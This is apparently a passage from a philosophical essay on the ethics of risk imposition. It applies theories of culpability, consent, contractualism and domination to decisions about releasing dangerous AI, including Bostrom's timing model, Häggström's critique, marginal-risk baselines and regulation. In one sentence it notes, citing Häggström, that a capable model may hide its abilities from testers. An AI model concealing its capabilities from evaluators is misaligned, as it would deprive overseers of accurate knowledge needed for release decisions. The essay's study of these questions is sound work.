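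Alexander and Ferzan also deny that results affect culpability. In one of their examples, twenty people join a gang by each firing a rifle at the same victim, knowing that only one rifle has a live round. It seems arbitrary to punish one of them much more severely because he happened to have the live round. Alexander and Ferzan ask why unexpected good results should not reduce blame if unexpected bad results increase it.

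In *Crime, Culpability and Moral Luck*, Walen (2010) defends the ordinary practice. He thinks people who choose wrongly take the risk of having to answer for the harm that follows. He also argues that punishing them for that harm shows that the victim matters, and that the state could not pursue everyone who takes a culpable risk. These arguments are about how much to punish people who have already chosen wrongly, so they do not show that the patient's recovery justifies the doctor's guess.

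### Two drivers and a donor heart

Comparing two drivers who impose the same risk for the same expected benefit helps to separate these views. Each drives a hospital car through a town at night with a donor heart in the boot, at the same speed and on the same route. Speeding raises the recipient's chance of survival from 70 to 80 per cent, but adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a pedestrian. It therefore saves an expected 0.1 lives and takes an expected 0.0001, a ratio of a thousand to one.

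The first driver is a courier who speeds to deliver the heart. The second is returning the car to the hospital and speeds for fun. Somebody put the heart in the boot by mistake, and the second driver doesn't know it is there.

The courier can count the benefit to the recipient on any of these views. If we judge the balance by the facts, the second driver can count it too, just as Robinson's theory allows Jill to benefit from having unknowingly prevented the murder. If we judge it by the evidence, the answer depends on whose evidence we use. The dispatcher's records may mention the heart, but if nothing in the car reveals it, then on the driver's evidence he has only his own enjoyment to set against the risk to a pedestrian's life. Alexander and Ferzan would say that he is just as reckless as if the boot were empty.

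The evidence-based balance view and the reasons view therefore give the same verdicts on these two drivers. They differ on a third driver, who knows about the heart but does not care about it and speeds only for fun. The table shows whether each driver may count the benefit to the recipient, where the evidence is what the driver can tell from inside the car.

| Driver | Balance judged by the facts | Balance judged by the evidence | Alexander and Ferzan | Reasons view |
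| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speeds to deliver the heart | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speeds for fun, unaware of the heart | Yes | No | No | No |
| Speeds for fun, aware of the heart | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |

Gardner's early test would depart from the last column only if having fun were a permitted reason for endangering people, which it presumably isn't.

Alexander and Ferzan's answer about the third driver is unclear because they state their test in two ways, both of which Simons quotes. In one passage, they weigh the risk against the interests that the person is "attempting to advance". The third driver is not attempting to help the recipient, so the heart does not count. But their model jury instruction includes any other reason that might justify the act, provided the person is aware of it, so under that instruction the heart does count. Jurors then discount each reason by how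 likely the person thought the relevant facts were to be true.

The jury instruction seems better for deciding whether the third driver should slow down. If he rang the dispatcher to ask, the dispatcher would tell him to keep going, whatever his motive. The instruction is less obviously right about his culpability, since he would have endangered people in the same way if he had not been carrying the heart. *Too Objective for Culpability* (2023) offers a way to explain this, because it holds that a person's culpability for an act need not match all the disregard for others that led to it. The third driver may be dangerously selfish even if this journey was justified.

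Gardner disagrees with Alexander and Ferzan about risks that the driver has failed to notice. For Gardner, an unnoticed risk still counts against an act, although an unnoticed benefit does not count in its favour. Alexander and Ferzan hold that neither affects the driver's culpability. So on their theory, a man who takes a blind bend at high speed is not culpable if he is sincerely confident that he can stop in time.

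Alexander and Ferzan accept this result even in a very hard case. Sam and Ruth put their child in the bath, leave the water running and go downstairs to greet some influential guests. They know they must return soon and have plenty of time, but they become absorbed in the party and forget. Alexander and Ferzan say that once the parents had forgotten, they had no power to make themselves remember, so it would be unjust to punish them for the child's death.

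Walen thinks this argument would excuse far too many people. A callous person usually believes that he cares enough about others, and he can't simply choose to believe otherwise at the moment he acts. If Sam and Ruth are not culpable because they could not have remembered, then the callous person is not culpable either. Alexander and Ferzan reply that people are responsible for misjudging how much a reason weighs but not for factual mistakes. They admit that they assert this without arguing for it. Walen would instead judge people by what they would have noticed if they had been reasonably attentive to others all along.

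Walen's standard gives a plausible verdict on developer C, which never looks at the evidence. On Alexander and Ferzan's theory, C could escape blame if it had no idea that its product might hurt anyone, but not if it avoided the evidence because it suspected what the evidence would show. Alexander and Ferzan also count what they call preconscious awareness. If a driver runs a red light with only a vague conscious sense that it is dangerous, they treat her as aware of the specific risks she would have recognised with a moment's thought. Simons doubts that we can reliably distinguish preconscious awareness from ordinary inattention.

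### When the same ratio is not enough

All these tests can treat a risk as a smaller version of a certain harm. A 20 per cent chance of killing someone would then count for a fifth as much as killing them. Simons uses an example from Leo Katz to show why this may be wrong. One driver, rushing to hospital, knowingly kills a pedestrian to save five passengers. Another takes a 20 per cent risk of killing a pedestrian to save one passenger. Both drivers save five lives for every expected death, but Simons thinks the first driver's choice is much harder to justify.

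Alexander and Ferzan give a similar example about building a tunnel. People accept large construction projects even though they can predict that a few people will die. In this case, though, the entire risk falls on Sam, who lives beside the site, cannot be moved, and has a rare condition that means repeated drilling will eventually kill him. The tunnel may be worth several deaths when nobody can predict who will die, but it doesn't follow that the builders may kill Sam. Alexander and Ferzan suggest that some acts may be justifiable only if many people share the risk.

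A supporter of the balance view can respond by giving extra weight to harms that are certain or fall on one known person. That would fit the examples, but the extra weight needs an explanation. Several philosophers have looked for that explanation in what the people at risk have agreed to, what they get in return, and how much say they have.

### Consent

Alexander and Ferzan describe two careful drivers. Deborah gets only the slightest enjoyment from driving, and Frankie is on her way to murder someone. Even careful driving creates some risk, so Alexander and Ferzan think it is a close question whether Deborah's journey is justified, and they call Frankie's reckless.

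Simons thinks that Deborah's driving is justified if other road users would not object to people driving safely for very slight reasons. He agrees that Frankie's driving is unjustified as described, but thinks it would probably be justifiable if she chose the car so that she could drop a friend at the shops on the way. The murder would still be wrong.

Actual consent limits what the person who gives it can complain about, but it is neither a reason that moves the risk-taker nor a reduction in the risk. A mountaineer who agrees to a dangerous climb may have no complaint against the guide, even if exposing a passer-by to the same danger would be outrageous. The reasons view adds that the guide should have good grounds for believing the mountaineer agreed, as the doctors in Edwards's three operations should have had for believing their patients did.

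But drivers cannot ask every pedestrian for permission, and if each pedestrian could refuse, nobody could drive. Simons therefore also appeals to *hypothetical consent*, which is what people would agree to with full information, not what they have actually agreed to. Presumably, people would agree to safe driving because they gain more from it than they lose. In that case, to say that they would consent is just to say that the balance is favourable for each of them.

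Some people want to be asked about a risk even if they might have accepted it. In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) discuss residents of Chandler, Arizona, who in 2018 slashed the tyres of self-driving cars on trial in their neighbourhood. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test". Showing that a well-informed resident would have agreed would not answer her complaint.

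### Fair shares of risk

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, suggests that people have a right not to be put in danger by others, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but they all get to drive in return. Someone who bears the danger and gets nothing back still has a valid complaint, even if the total benefit outweighs the total risk.

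*Contractualists* develop this idea by comparing the objections each person could raise to a principle. Like Scanlon, they ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and they do not let many small benefits together outweigh one person's much larger loss. On this view, it would be wrong to kill Bob to spare ten million people a slight discomfort. But they disagree about how to apply this test to risks.

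*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) illustrates the disagreement with air travel. Pieces of aircraft occasionally fall off in flight and injure people below. Suppose ten million people live under flight paths and never fly, and each has a one in a million chance of being severely injured this way over a lifetime. We should expect about ten of them to be severely injured. Jeb, an Amish farmer, loses his left arm when debris hits him while he is tilling his field.

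*Ex ante* contractualists consider each person's position before anything happens. At that point, Jeb can complain only of a tiny risk, and passengers would lose a great deal if nobody could fly, so air travel is permissible. *Ex post* contractualists think that if we know someone will lose an arm, we should give that person's complaint its full weight even before we know who it will be. Losing an arm is worse than missing a flight, so air travel seems wrong.

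The ex post view looks much too strict, because many ordinary activities will injure somebody if enough people take part. Endörfer limits it to foreseeable harms, and says a harm is foreseeable if each of *n* people has roughly a 1 in *n* chance of suffering it. He treats this as equivalent to near certainty that someone will suffer the harm, but if the risks are independent, the chance is only about 63 per cent. The discrepancy does not affect Jeb's case, where the chance of at least one injury is over 99.99 per cent.

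Endörfer thinks the ex ante view has a worse problem, which he calls the callousness objection. Rahul Kumar, a philosopher who defends the view, says air travel is permissible if airlines take due care and compensate anyone they injure. But if Jeb's only complaint is about a one in a million risk, it is hard to see why anyone should owe him compensation for losing an arm. If fair compensation for an arm is £500,000, a one in a million chance of losing it is worth 50p. The airlines could pay 50p to each of the ten million people. This would cost £5 million, the same as compensating ten injured people in full, but Jeb would get only 50p.

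An ex ante contractualist might reply that people under flight paths would do better to put their 50p into an insurance fund, which could then pay Jeb in full. That seems sensible, but it makes his compensation depend on his neighbours' prudence, when those who benefit from the flights are the obvious people to owe it.

Endörfer argues that the ex post view is less strict if compensation reduces the victim's loss. This may be plausible for broken windows or a few months off work. It is less convincing for the loss of an arm, and no compensation could make a dead person's loss smaller than the inconvenience of not flying. Contractualists who permit air travel therefore probably have to give some weight to how unlikely each person was to suffer the harm, and find a separate reason for compensating victims in full when it happens.

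A fairness condition concerns the balance of benefit over risk, but it applies to each person's gains and losses as well as the total. Motives do not affect it, because an airline that flies purely for profit imposes the same burden on Jeb as one that flies out of love for humanity.

### Being at another person's mercy

Suppose that while you are asleep, a friend loads one bullet into a revolver, holds it to your head and pulls the trigger for fun. The gun doesn't fire, and you never find out. He has wronged you, although he did you no physical harm and caused you no fear.

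The balance view can explain much of this, because a moment's amusement does not outweigh a one in six chance of death. But some philosophers think it misses what is distinctive about the wrong. Aaron James says people have an interest in controlling their own exposure to danger. John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying traps in someone's path. Even if the person never steps on one, he has fewer safe routes, and whoever laid them has claimed authority over his life. Maria Paola Ferretti also emphasises lost options, but she treats them as a loss of freedom and puts less weight on who has taken control.

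Oberdiek's comparison fits a polluted river or a dangerous road better than it fits the sleeper, who has no plans that the revolver could disrupt. Maheshwari and Nyholm focus on the friend's power. They draw on Philip Pettit's idea of *domination*, which is being subject to a power that someone else can use at will and with impunity. In Pettit's example, an enslaved person whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time.

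They apply this to the self-driving cars in Arizona. Companies had moved their trials there from states with stricter safety rules, such as California, and the law did not require anyone to consult the residents. Their other main case concerns cleaners in Amazon's San Francisco offices in March 2020. The cleaners complained that contractors had sent them into offices without telling them that people with the coronavirus had used them. The cleaners depended on their employers for their safety, and could not easily refuse the work without losing their income.

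On this account, the objection depends on neither the risk-taker's reasons nor the balance of benefit over risk. The kind master's good intentions leave the enslaved man just as dependent on him, and a low probability of interference does not remove the master's power. Some outside control would help, such as giving the people at risk a say in the decision or making the risk-taker answerable to a court.

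Maheshwari and Nyholm think that dominating someone in this way is likely to make a risk impermissible, whatever the benefits. That seems too strong. Suppose a village's only doctor answers to nobody and has to decide overnight whether to use a risky treatment to stop an epidemic. The villagers are at her mercy, and they have good reason to want a different arrangement before the next epidemic. But if the treatment is their best chance, she should surely use it. Maheshwari and Nyholm also say that a drunk driver dominates the people he endangers. He can endanger them at will, but he doesn't have much impunity, because the police can arrest him and a court can imprison him.

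Their account is more persuasive about standing arrangements than about single emergencies. In many countries, ambulance drivers may exceed the speed limit, but only under rules that the public can change. They are also specially trained and can lose their jobs for driving badly. A private motorist who found a donor heart in his boot might decide to race through town. Even if he had an ambulance driver's skill, created the same risk and acted for the same good reason, pedestrians would be depending on a stranger's own opinion of when he may endanger them.

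## Can expected benefits justify releasing a dangerous AI system?

A company that releases a dangerous AI system endangers people who have never dealt with it, as the motorist with the donor heart endangers pedestrians. The best argument for releasing it anyway is that people are already dying of things that more capable AI might prevent, so holding it back also leads to deaths. Bostrom, a philosopher long known for warning about threats to human survival, makes the most ambitious version of this argument. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when people now alive should want someone to launch a *superintelligence*, roughly an AI system far more capable than any human being.

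### Bostrom's patient

Critics often compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares it to dangerous surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without treatment. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence with the right goals could cure disease and reverse ageing.

His simplest model compares launching at once with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

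(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Launching the system would raise life expectancy at any risk below about 97.1 per cent. If success added only 20 years to the average life, launching would still do so at any risk below 33.3 per cent.

In practice people can also wait, which gives researchers time to make the system safer while other people go on dying. Suppose that launching today would carry a 20 per cent risk and that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year would then lower the risk by two percentage points. But about 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and each would lose an 80 per cent chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of two percentage points. The two effects roughly cancel out, and the model's exact answer is to wait 8.1 months. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times for other starting points:

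| Risk of killing everyone if launched today | Research removes 10% of the risk a year | Research removes 50% of the risk a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | No wait | No wait |
| 5% | No wait | 6.8 months |
| 20% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 4.8 years |

If research never reduced the risk, the simple model would favour launching at once even at a 95 per cent risk, because nobody would gain anything by waiting.

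These results assume that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. If people value each later year 3 per cent less than the one before, and research makes no progress, the model recommends never launching at a 50 per cent risk. Bostrom also allows for caution, since few people would flip a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying on the spot. But suppose the model includes caution, a 3 per cent discount and a better quality of life after the launch. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the model still recommends launching after 8.4 years, when the chance of killing everyone is about one in five.

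Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly until someone can build it, then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it. In his model with safety tests, the best plan is to launch if the tests go well and wait if they don't, rather than to set a fixed date. He points out that testing is valuable only if the people in charge let the results affect their decision. Developer B's check has no value of this kind, because B would have released its model whatever the result.

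Bostrom does not recommend a policy in the paper. He considers only people already alive, and says a full judgement would have to include other things. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to less careful developers or secret military projects.

### The taxi and the bridge

The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, starts from a much less sympathetic case. A man is in a taxi with his two closest relatives when a drawbridge begins to rise in front of them. The driver suggests jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström thinks any sane passenger would refuse.

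He compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, deciding whether to release GPT-5, which was not yet out when Häggström wrote. Häggström thinks Altman should be more cautious than the driver because nobody knows the probability of disaster from a new AI model, the stakes are far higher, and the driver at least asks his passengers. But the higher stakes also give some reason for release, because a useful AI model may do vastly more good than getting three people home early.

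The taxi and the operation differ mainly in what happens if people refuse the risk. The passengers will cross the bridge five minutes later, but Bostrom's patient will die. Releasing a single commercial model is usually closer to the taxi ride, since releasing it a month earlier would not save the 170,000 people who die each day. To use Bostrom's figures, a company would have to show that this particular release brings the cure for ageing closer.

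Häggström also calculates that a release with a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth would cause 8,000 deaths in expectation. That is a great many deaths for one product, but about as many people die every 68 minutes, at 170,000 a day. Counting only deaths, a release that brought the end of ordinary death forward by that long would break even.

Häggström does not think an expected loss of 8,000 lives settles the matter either, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. Crossing the street has a minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, but people still cross. If we included the 10,000 trillion people who might live on Earth in future, an older estimate of Bostrom's, the expected loss from the same one in a million risk would be ten billion lives. Häggström thinks there is no need to argue about the distant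 future when people alive now are in danger.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of human extinction that someone would accept from AI development, and puts his own at 2 per cent. He thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers that are at least as serious. With eight billion people alive, a 2 per cent chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a forerunner of Bostrom's model, also found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In Binder's model, selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take even bigger gambles. If that is right, the people who decide on a release may accept risks that are good for them but too high for humanity as a whole.

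Häggström believes that the current risk is well into double-digit percentages, though he gives no exact figure of his own. He accepts that others may dispute this and argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release anything. He doubts that their present tests can show this, because no set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, a capable model may hide its abilities from the testers, and the testers are already exposed to the model while they test it.

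If Häggström is right about the tests, developers may not know enough to calculate the expected harm. He compares their position to that of the physicists who prepared the first nuclear test in 1945. Some of them had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but in their report they described further work on the question as "highly desirable". We now know that the explosion could not have ignited the atmosphere, but that doesn't show that the people in charge had enough evidence at the time to go ahead.

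### A small risk taken many times

Even someone who accepts a 2 per cent risk has to say whether it applies to each release or to all of them together. Häggström points out that if the risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for every rival company's models too. If each release carries an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ. The total risk is 18.3 per cent after ten releases and first exceeds 50 per cent after 35. To keep the total at 2 per cent over 35 releases, each one could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

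The releases are probably not independent, because companies use similar methods. Suppose the danger depends entirely on whether one widely used safety technique works, and if it doesn't, the first release will kill everyone. The total risk is then 2 per cent however many releases follow. But later models will be more capable, so a technique that was good enough for the first may fail on the tenth.

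Aaronson's figure was for AI development as a whole, so he is not committed to accepting a 2 per cent risk for each release. A supporter of the balance view can likewise judge the whole series instead of each release. But then somebody has to divide the total permitted risk among competing companies, and no company can do that alone. Each could keep to a limit that seems modest while their releases together carry a risk that nobody would have approved.

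### Whose agreement counts?

Bostrom's patient decides whether to have the operation. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the odds, but a company that launches a superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who object.

People also have different amounts to gain. Bostrom observes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more reason to want an early launch than those who are comfortable and secure. Suppose that success would add 20 years to every life. Someone with 5 years left would gain on average from a launch if the risk were below 80 per cent, but someone with 60 years left would gain only if it were below 25 per cent. A launch with a 50 per cent risk would therefore be a good gamble for the first person but a very bad one for the second, who could not opt out of it any more than the first could.

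Häggström does not ask for each person's consent, because neither large projects nor driving could easily go ahead if any one person could block them. But Hansson argues that it is wrong to call an arrangement informed consent if people cannot refuse it. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In a later reply to Bostrom, *Full speed ahead!*, he says the minimum requirement should be the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He finds it shocking that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

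A world vote would partly answer the complaint that people are at a company's mercy, because the company would no longer be deciding for them. But the minority would still have no way out, and the result would not show that the gamble was a good one, since voters can also misjudge a risk. Häggström expects most people to reject Bostrom's kind of bargain with some incredulity, even at a 1 per cent risk and with the prospect of living to 1,000. That is a guess, but he is probably right that most people care about things that life expectancy leaves out, such as whether there will be any later generations.

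If nobody can hold such a vote, a developer might at least assume that people are cautious. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss the philosopher Lara Buchak's rule that when we decide for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. In her example, a driver finds that her car's back seatbelts are broken. She needs her passengers' permission to drive them without seatbelts, but she doesn't need it to turn up late because she was fixing the belts.

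Clatterbuck and colleagues object that excessive caution can also leave people worse off. A financial adviser who avoids every risk may lose a client most of their potential gains, and the rule rests on an undefended assumption that this matters less than a loss. Bostrom could make the same objection with much higher stakes, since some of his passengers would die before the seatbelts were fixed. Many people would reply that killing someone is worse than failing to save someone else, as Thomson's case of Charles suggests. A supporter of the balance view can accommodate this by weighting deaths that the launch causes more heavily than deaths it prevents. But Bostrom's model weights them equally, so anyone who accepts the distinction will reject his cut-offs even if all his predictions are correct.

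### Total risk and marginal risk

If a company's rivals mean that similar systems will exist whatever it does, it may prefer to consider only its *marginal risk*, which is the risk that its release adds to what would exist without it. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there was a broad consensus that people should judge the risks of releasing models more openly in this way. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the idea to *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It holds that such a model adds very little risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to obtain, but notes that most evaluations still do not make this comparison systematically.

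The two baselines can give opposite answers. Suppose that only two companies can build a certain kind of model, and that these are the expected effects on the number of lives:

| Who releases | Lives saved | Lives lost | Net effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither company | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One company | 1,000 | 3,000 | −2,000 |
| Both companies | 1,500 | 3,200 | −1,700 |

The second release does less harm than the first because criminals already have a model to misuse, and it still does some good because competition makes the models cheaper and better. If the first company is certain that the second will release, its own release saves another 500 people and kills another 200, a net gain of 300 lives. But the second company can make the same argument, and if both release, 1,700 more people die than if neither had.

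The marginal argument also requires the first company to be about 87 per cent sure that its rival will release. If the rival holds back, the first company's release causes a net loss of 2,000 lives instead of saving a net 300, so its expected effect is positive only above that level of confidence. This threshold assumes that the company's decision does not influence the rival. If the rival plans to release but might follow the company's example, the company should hold back as long as doing so has more than a 15 per cent chance of persuading the rival to do the same.

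*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies count the systems they expect from competitors as part of the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. It also asks whether the baseline should include a company's own earlier models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects this for open-weight models, arguing that using existing models as the baseline could easily let the overall risk grow exponentially. For example, if each release is allowed to increase the existing risk by a tenth, an initial risk of 1 per cent could reach about 28 per cent after 35 more releases.

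The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "boiling frog" problem and recommends setting a tolerable level of risk before comparing marginal risks. That order seems right, because comparing marginal risks is useful for choosing between options once the total risk is tolerable, but cannot show that the total is tolerable.

A company usually has options other than releasing a system publicly or withholding it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a company that can first give a new system only to defenders, such as people who repair security flaws, which leaves attackers one generation behind. In this model, welfare depends on the gap in ability between the two sides, not on how capable the newest system is. In the example of the two companies, a limited release to hospitals and security teams might save 400 of the extra 500 people and cause only 20 of the extra 200 deaths, for a net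 gain of 380 lives instead of 300. A public release would then be the wrong choice, even if it was better than not releasing the system at all.

It also matters who gains access. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that a release can narrow the gap between rich and poor users while increasing the world's total dangerous capability. The people it helps, who could not get the closed systems, may be defenders or attackers. The paper recommends that a company list the groups affected, estimate each group's chance of getting access with and without the release, and state what would make it reconsider the decision. This would be good practice for anyone who claims that rivals will release anyway, because it replaces a vague prediction with a probability that other people can check.

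### Baselines that a company helped to create

Companies in a race have usually done something to start it or speed it up. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but did not trust DeepMind. Anthropic and xAI began because their founders did not trust OpenAI. Each company could sincerely name the others as its reason to go fast. Häggström thinks this distrust and the belief that someone else will build superintelligence anyway help explain what the companies do, but do not automatically excuse it.

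A man who sets fire to a block of flats and then breaks down a neighbour's door to rescue a child is right to break down the door, but the rescue doesn't justify the fire. A company can be in the same position. If a rival really will release a dangerous system whatever happens, the company may take that into account when it decides what to do today, but it can't use that fact to justify the years of racing that made the rival so determined. The racing should be judged against what would have happened if the company had behaved differently from the start.

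The baseline is also less fixed than it looks to the company. Its rival's plans depend partly on what it is expected to do, so "they will release anyway" may be true only because both companies keep acting on it. Häggström compares companies that reason like this to people who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. If the two companies in the example cared only about lives, they would not be in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would prefer to hold back if it could be sure that the other would. A promise that both could verify would then be enough to stop them from releasing. If they care mainly about revenue, releasing may earn each of them more whatever the other does, and the promise would also need penalties. The companies' motives would therefore affect which row of the table came about, though not the numbers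 in it.

### A margin for error

These calculations all rely on estimates that could be badly wrong. Some people who worry about AI have therefore proposed that nobody should impose a serious risk on others unless the expected benefits far exceed the expected harms. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, but benefits ten times as large might be, if the people deciding were confident that their estimates were not off by a factor of ten.

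One good reason to require more than a bare surplus of expected benefit over risk is that the risk estimates that lead to releases will tend to be too low. When several companies estimate the same risk, the company with the lowest estimate is likely to release first. Developer E is an extreme case. A company that expects to make a fortune may also find it easier to believe a low estimate.

The safety margin makes surprisingly little difference in Bostrom's most optimistic case, where a successful launch would add 1,360 years to the average life. Requiring the expected gain in years of life to be ten times the expected loss lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97.1 to about 77 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, the same requirement lowers the highest acceptable risk from 33.3 to about 4.8 per cent. The acceptable risk therefore depends far more on the size of the hoped-for benefit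 than on the safety margin, and that size is at least as uncertain as the risk itself.

The usual objection is that such a rule would severely limit careful companies. If a release could do great harm, an honest developer would hardly ever find that its benefits were ten times its risks, so it would stop while careless developers carried on. One can reply that the rule may still be a good one. That depends on how much a careful company improves the race by staying in it, which is again the disagreement over baselines.

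An alternative is to require a 95 per cent chance that the release does more good than harm, after allowing for the company's bias. This is easier to satisfy when the estimates are good, but it ignores how bad the other 5 per cent could be, so a release with a 4 per cent chance of killing everyone could pass. Another suggestion is to look for agreement among a large and varied group of people who have studied the decision and have no financial interest in it. That wouldn't remove the uncertainty, but it should at least catch E's mistake.

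### Verdicts on the five developers

The five developers meet the tenfold standard exactly, with an expected 5,000 lives saved and 500 lost. We also assume that no rival would have released anything, so the total and marginal figures are the same. The table shows which developers were justified. In it, "the facts" means how things turned out, "the evidence" means the best evidence available, and Gardner's column applies his early test.

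| Developer | Balance, by the facts | Balance, by the evidence | Gardner | Simester | Edwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: careful, for the benefits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: careful, only for revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes, if revenue is a permitted reason | Yes, if awareness is enough | No |
| C: never looks, for revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes, if revenue is a permitted reason | No | No |
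| D: careful, for the benefits, unlucky | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| E: relies on a bad estimate, for the benefits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Oddly, Gardner's test can justify C, which never looked at the evidence, but not D, which did everything right. Gardner judges the weight of the reasons by the facts, and D's model killed more people than it saved, so Gardner would only excuse D. D could answer that a good chance of saving lives is itself a fact and a reason to act. If so, D passes all the tests that A passes. That seems the better way to apply the tests to risks, because otherwise no developer could know whether it was justified until afterwards.

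B and C can pass Gardner's test because the lives saved keep the balance favourable, so they may act for revenue if revenue is a permitted reason. It is hard to say whether it is. We let companies sell cars and medicines for profit even though some customers will die, but nobody may kill for profit. A release that the company expects to kill 500 strangers partly resembles both cases. If profit is an excluded reason for imposing this kind of risk, B and C both fail the test.

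B passes Simester's test, but C does not. Revenue is not a sufficient reason to accept 500 deaths. But B does not intend the deaths so, like the landowner with the trout pond, it only needs to be aware of a sufficient reason, and it knows how many lives its model is expected to save. C is not aware of any such reason. If Simester also applied his stricter requirement to side effects, B would fail too.

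B fails Edwards's test because managers who would have released the model even after a bad check must think, unreasonably, that revenue is worth 500 lives. Many real companies may be less extreme. Suppose B's managers wanted only the revenue but would have cancelled the release if the expected harm had exceeded the expected benefit. They might then pass the test, like a woman in Defender 3 who would have put up with the push if nobody had been behind her. On this view, a company's desire for money matters less than whether it would have cancelled a release that it expected to do more harm than good.

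E is the reverse of B. It passes Simester's test because it has a sufficient reason, but fails Edwards's because its estimate gave it no reasonable grounds. If we weigh benefit against risk using the best evidence, we treat E and C as leniently as A, because we assess the release and not how the company reached its decision. If we judged E and C only by evidence they had and could reasonably rely on, neither could show that its release was justified.

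All the verdicts in the evidence column also depend on counting every possible outcome. Suppose that, on the best evidence, each release has an additional one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. By Häggström's arithmetic, that adds 8,000 expected deaths to the original 500, against the same 5,000 lives saved. The verdict in the evidence column would then be "No" for all five developers, even though the actual outcomes would be the same. A would also fail Edwards's test, unless A had good reason to give such a small probability less than its full weight.

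## Should rules on AI release test the developer's reasons or only the balance?

A regulator ruling on the five developers would see the models, the test results and whatever documents the companies handed over. From these it could work out whether the expected benefits exceed the expected harms, but it would struggle to find out that B cares only about revenue, because B's managers could submit the same paperwork as A's. Most rules on dangerous products avoid this difficulty by ignoring the applicant's motives.

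### Rules that consider only the balance

Radiation protection has the plainest rule that tests only the balance. Under the principle of justification in the International Commission on Radiological Protection's *2007 Recommendations*, any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation "should do more good than harm". Most governments follow the Commission's advice. A clinic that buys an X-ray machine to make money can satisfy this principle as well as one that buys it to help patients.

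The Commission requires more than a favourable total. It also wants doses kept as low as is reasonably achievable, and it limits the dose any one person may receive, except as a patient. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues similarly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk from AI depends on how developers build their systems, so deciding whether to build them isn't enough.

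Rules like this can also exclude some benefits from the balance. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standards rule out putting radioactive material in toys or jewellery, and X-raying people for art or publicity. The exclusion depends on what the activity is for, so an inspector can enforce it without knowing what a particular toymaker wants.

Medicines regulators work in much the same way. European law requires them to refuse a medicine if its balance of benefit and risk is unfavourable, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a similar comparison. Thalidomide had caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In 1998, the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women. The manufacturer presumably wanted to make money, but this was not held against the drug.

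The European Union's AI Act comes closer to limiting risk than to weighing it against benefit. Providers of high-risk systems must reduce risk until what remains is acceptable. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, says that companies should go ahead only if they find the large-scale risks acceptable. Companies write the criteria themselves but must include a safety margin. They must also give the EU's AI Office their reasons for proceeding, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and an account of how they made the decision. Officials can therefore learn something about a company's reasoning, but the test is still whether the risk is acceptable.

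### When the stated grounds decide the case

American courts are stricter with government agencies. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the managers of a utility holding company had bought some of its preferred shares while the company was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them exchange these shares on the same terms as other shareholders, citing earlier court decisions about managers' duties. The Supreme Court held that those decisions did not support the SEC's order. It would not uphold the order on other grounds that the SEC had not used, even if good ones existed.

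The SEC then reissued the order with a better explanation, and the Court upheld it in 1947. *Chenery* therefore requires an agency to give a good reason, but that reason need not be the agency's actual motive.

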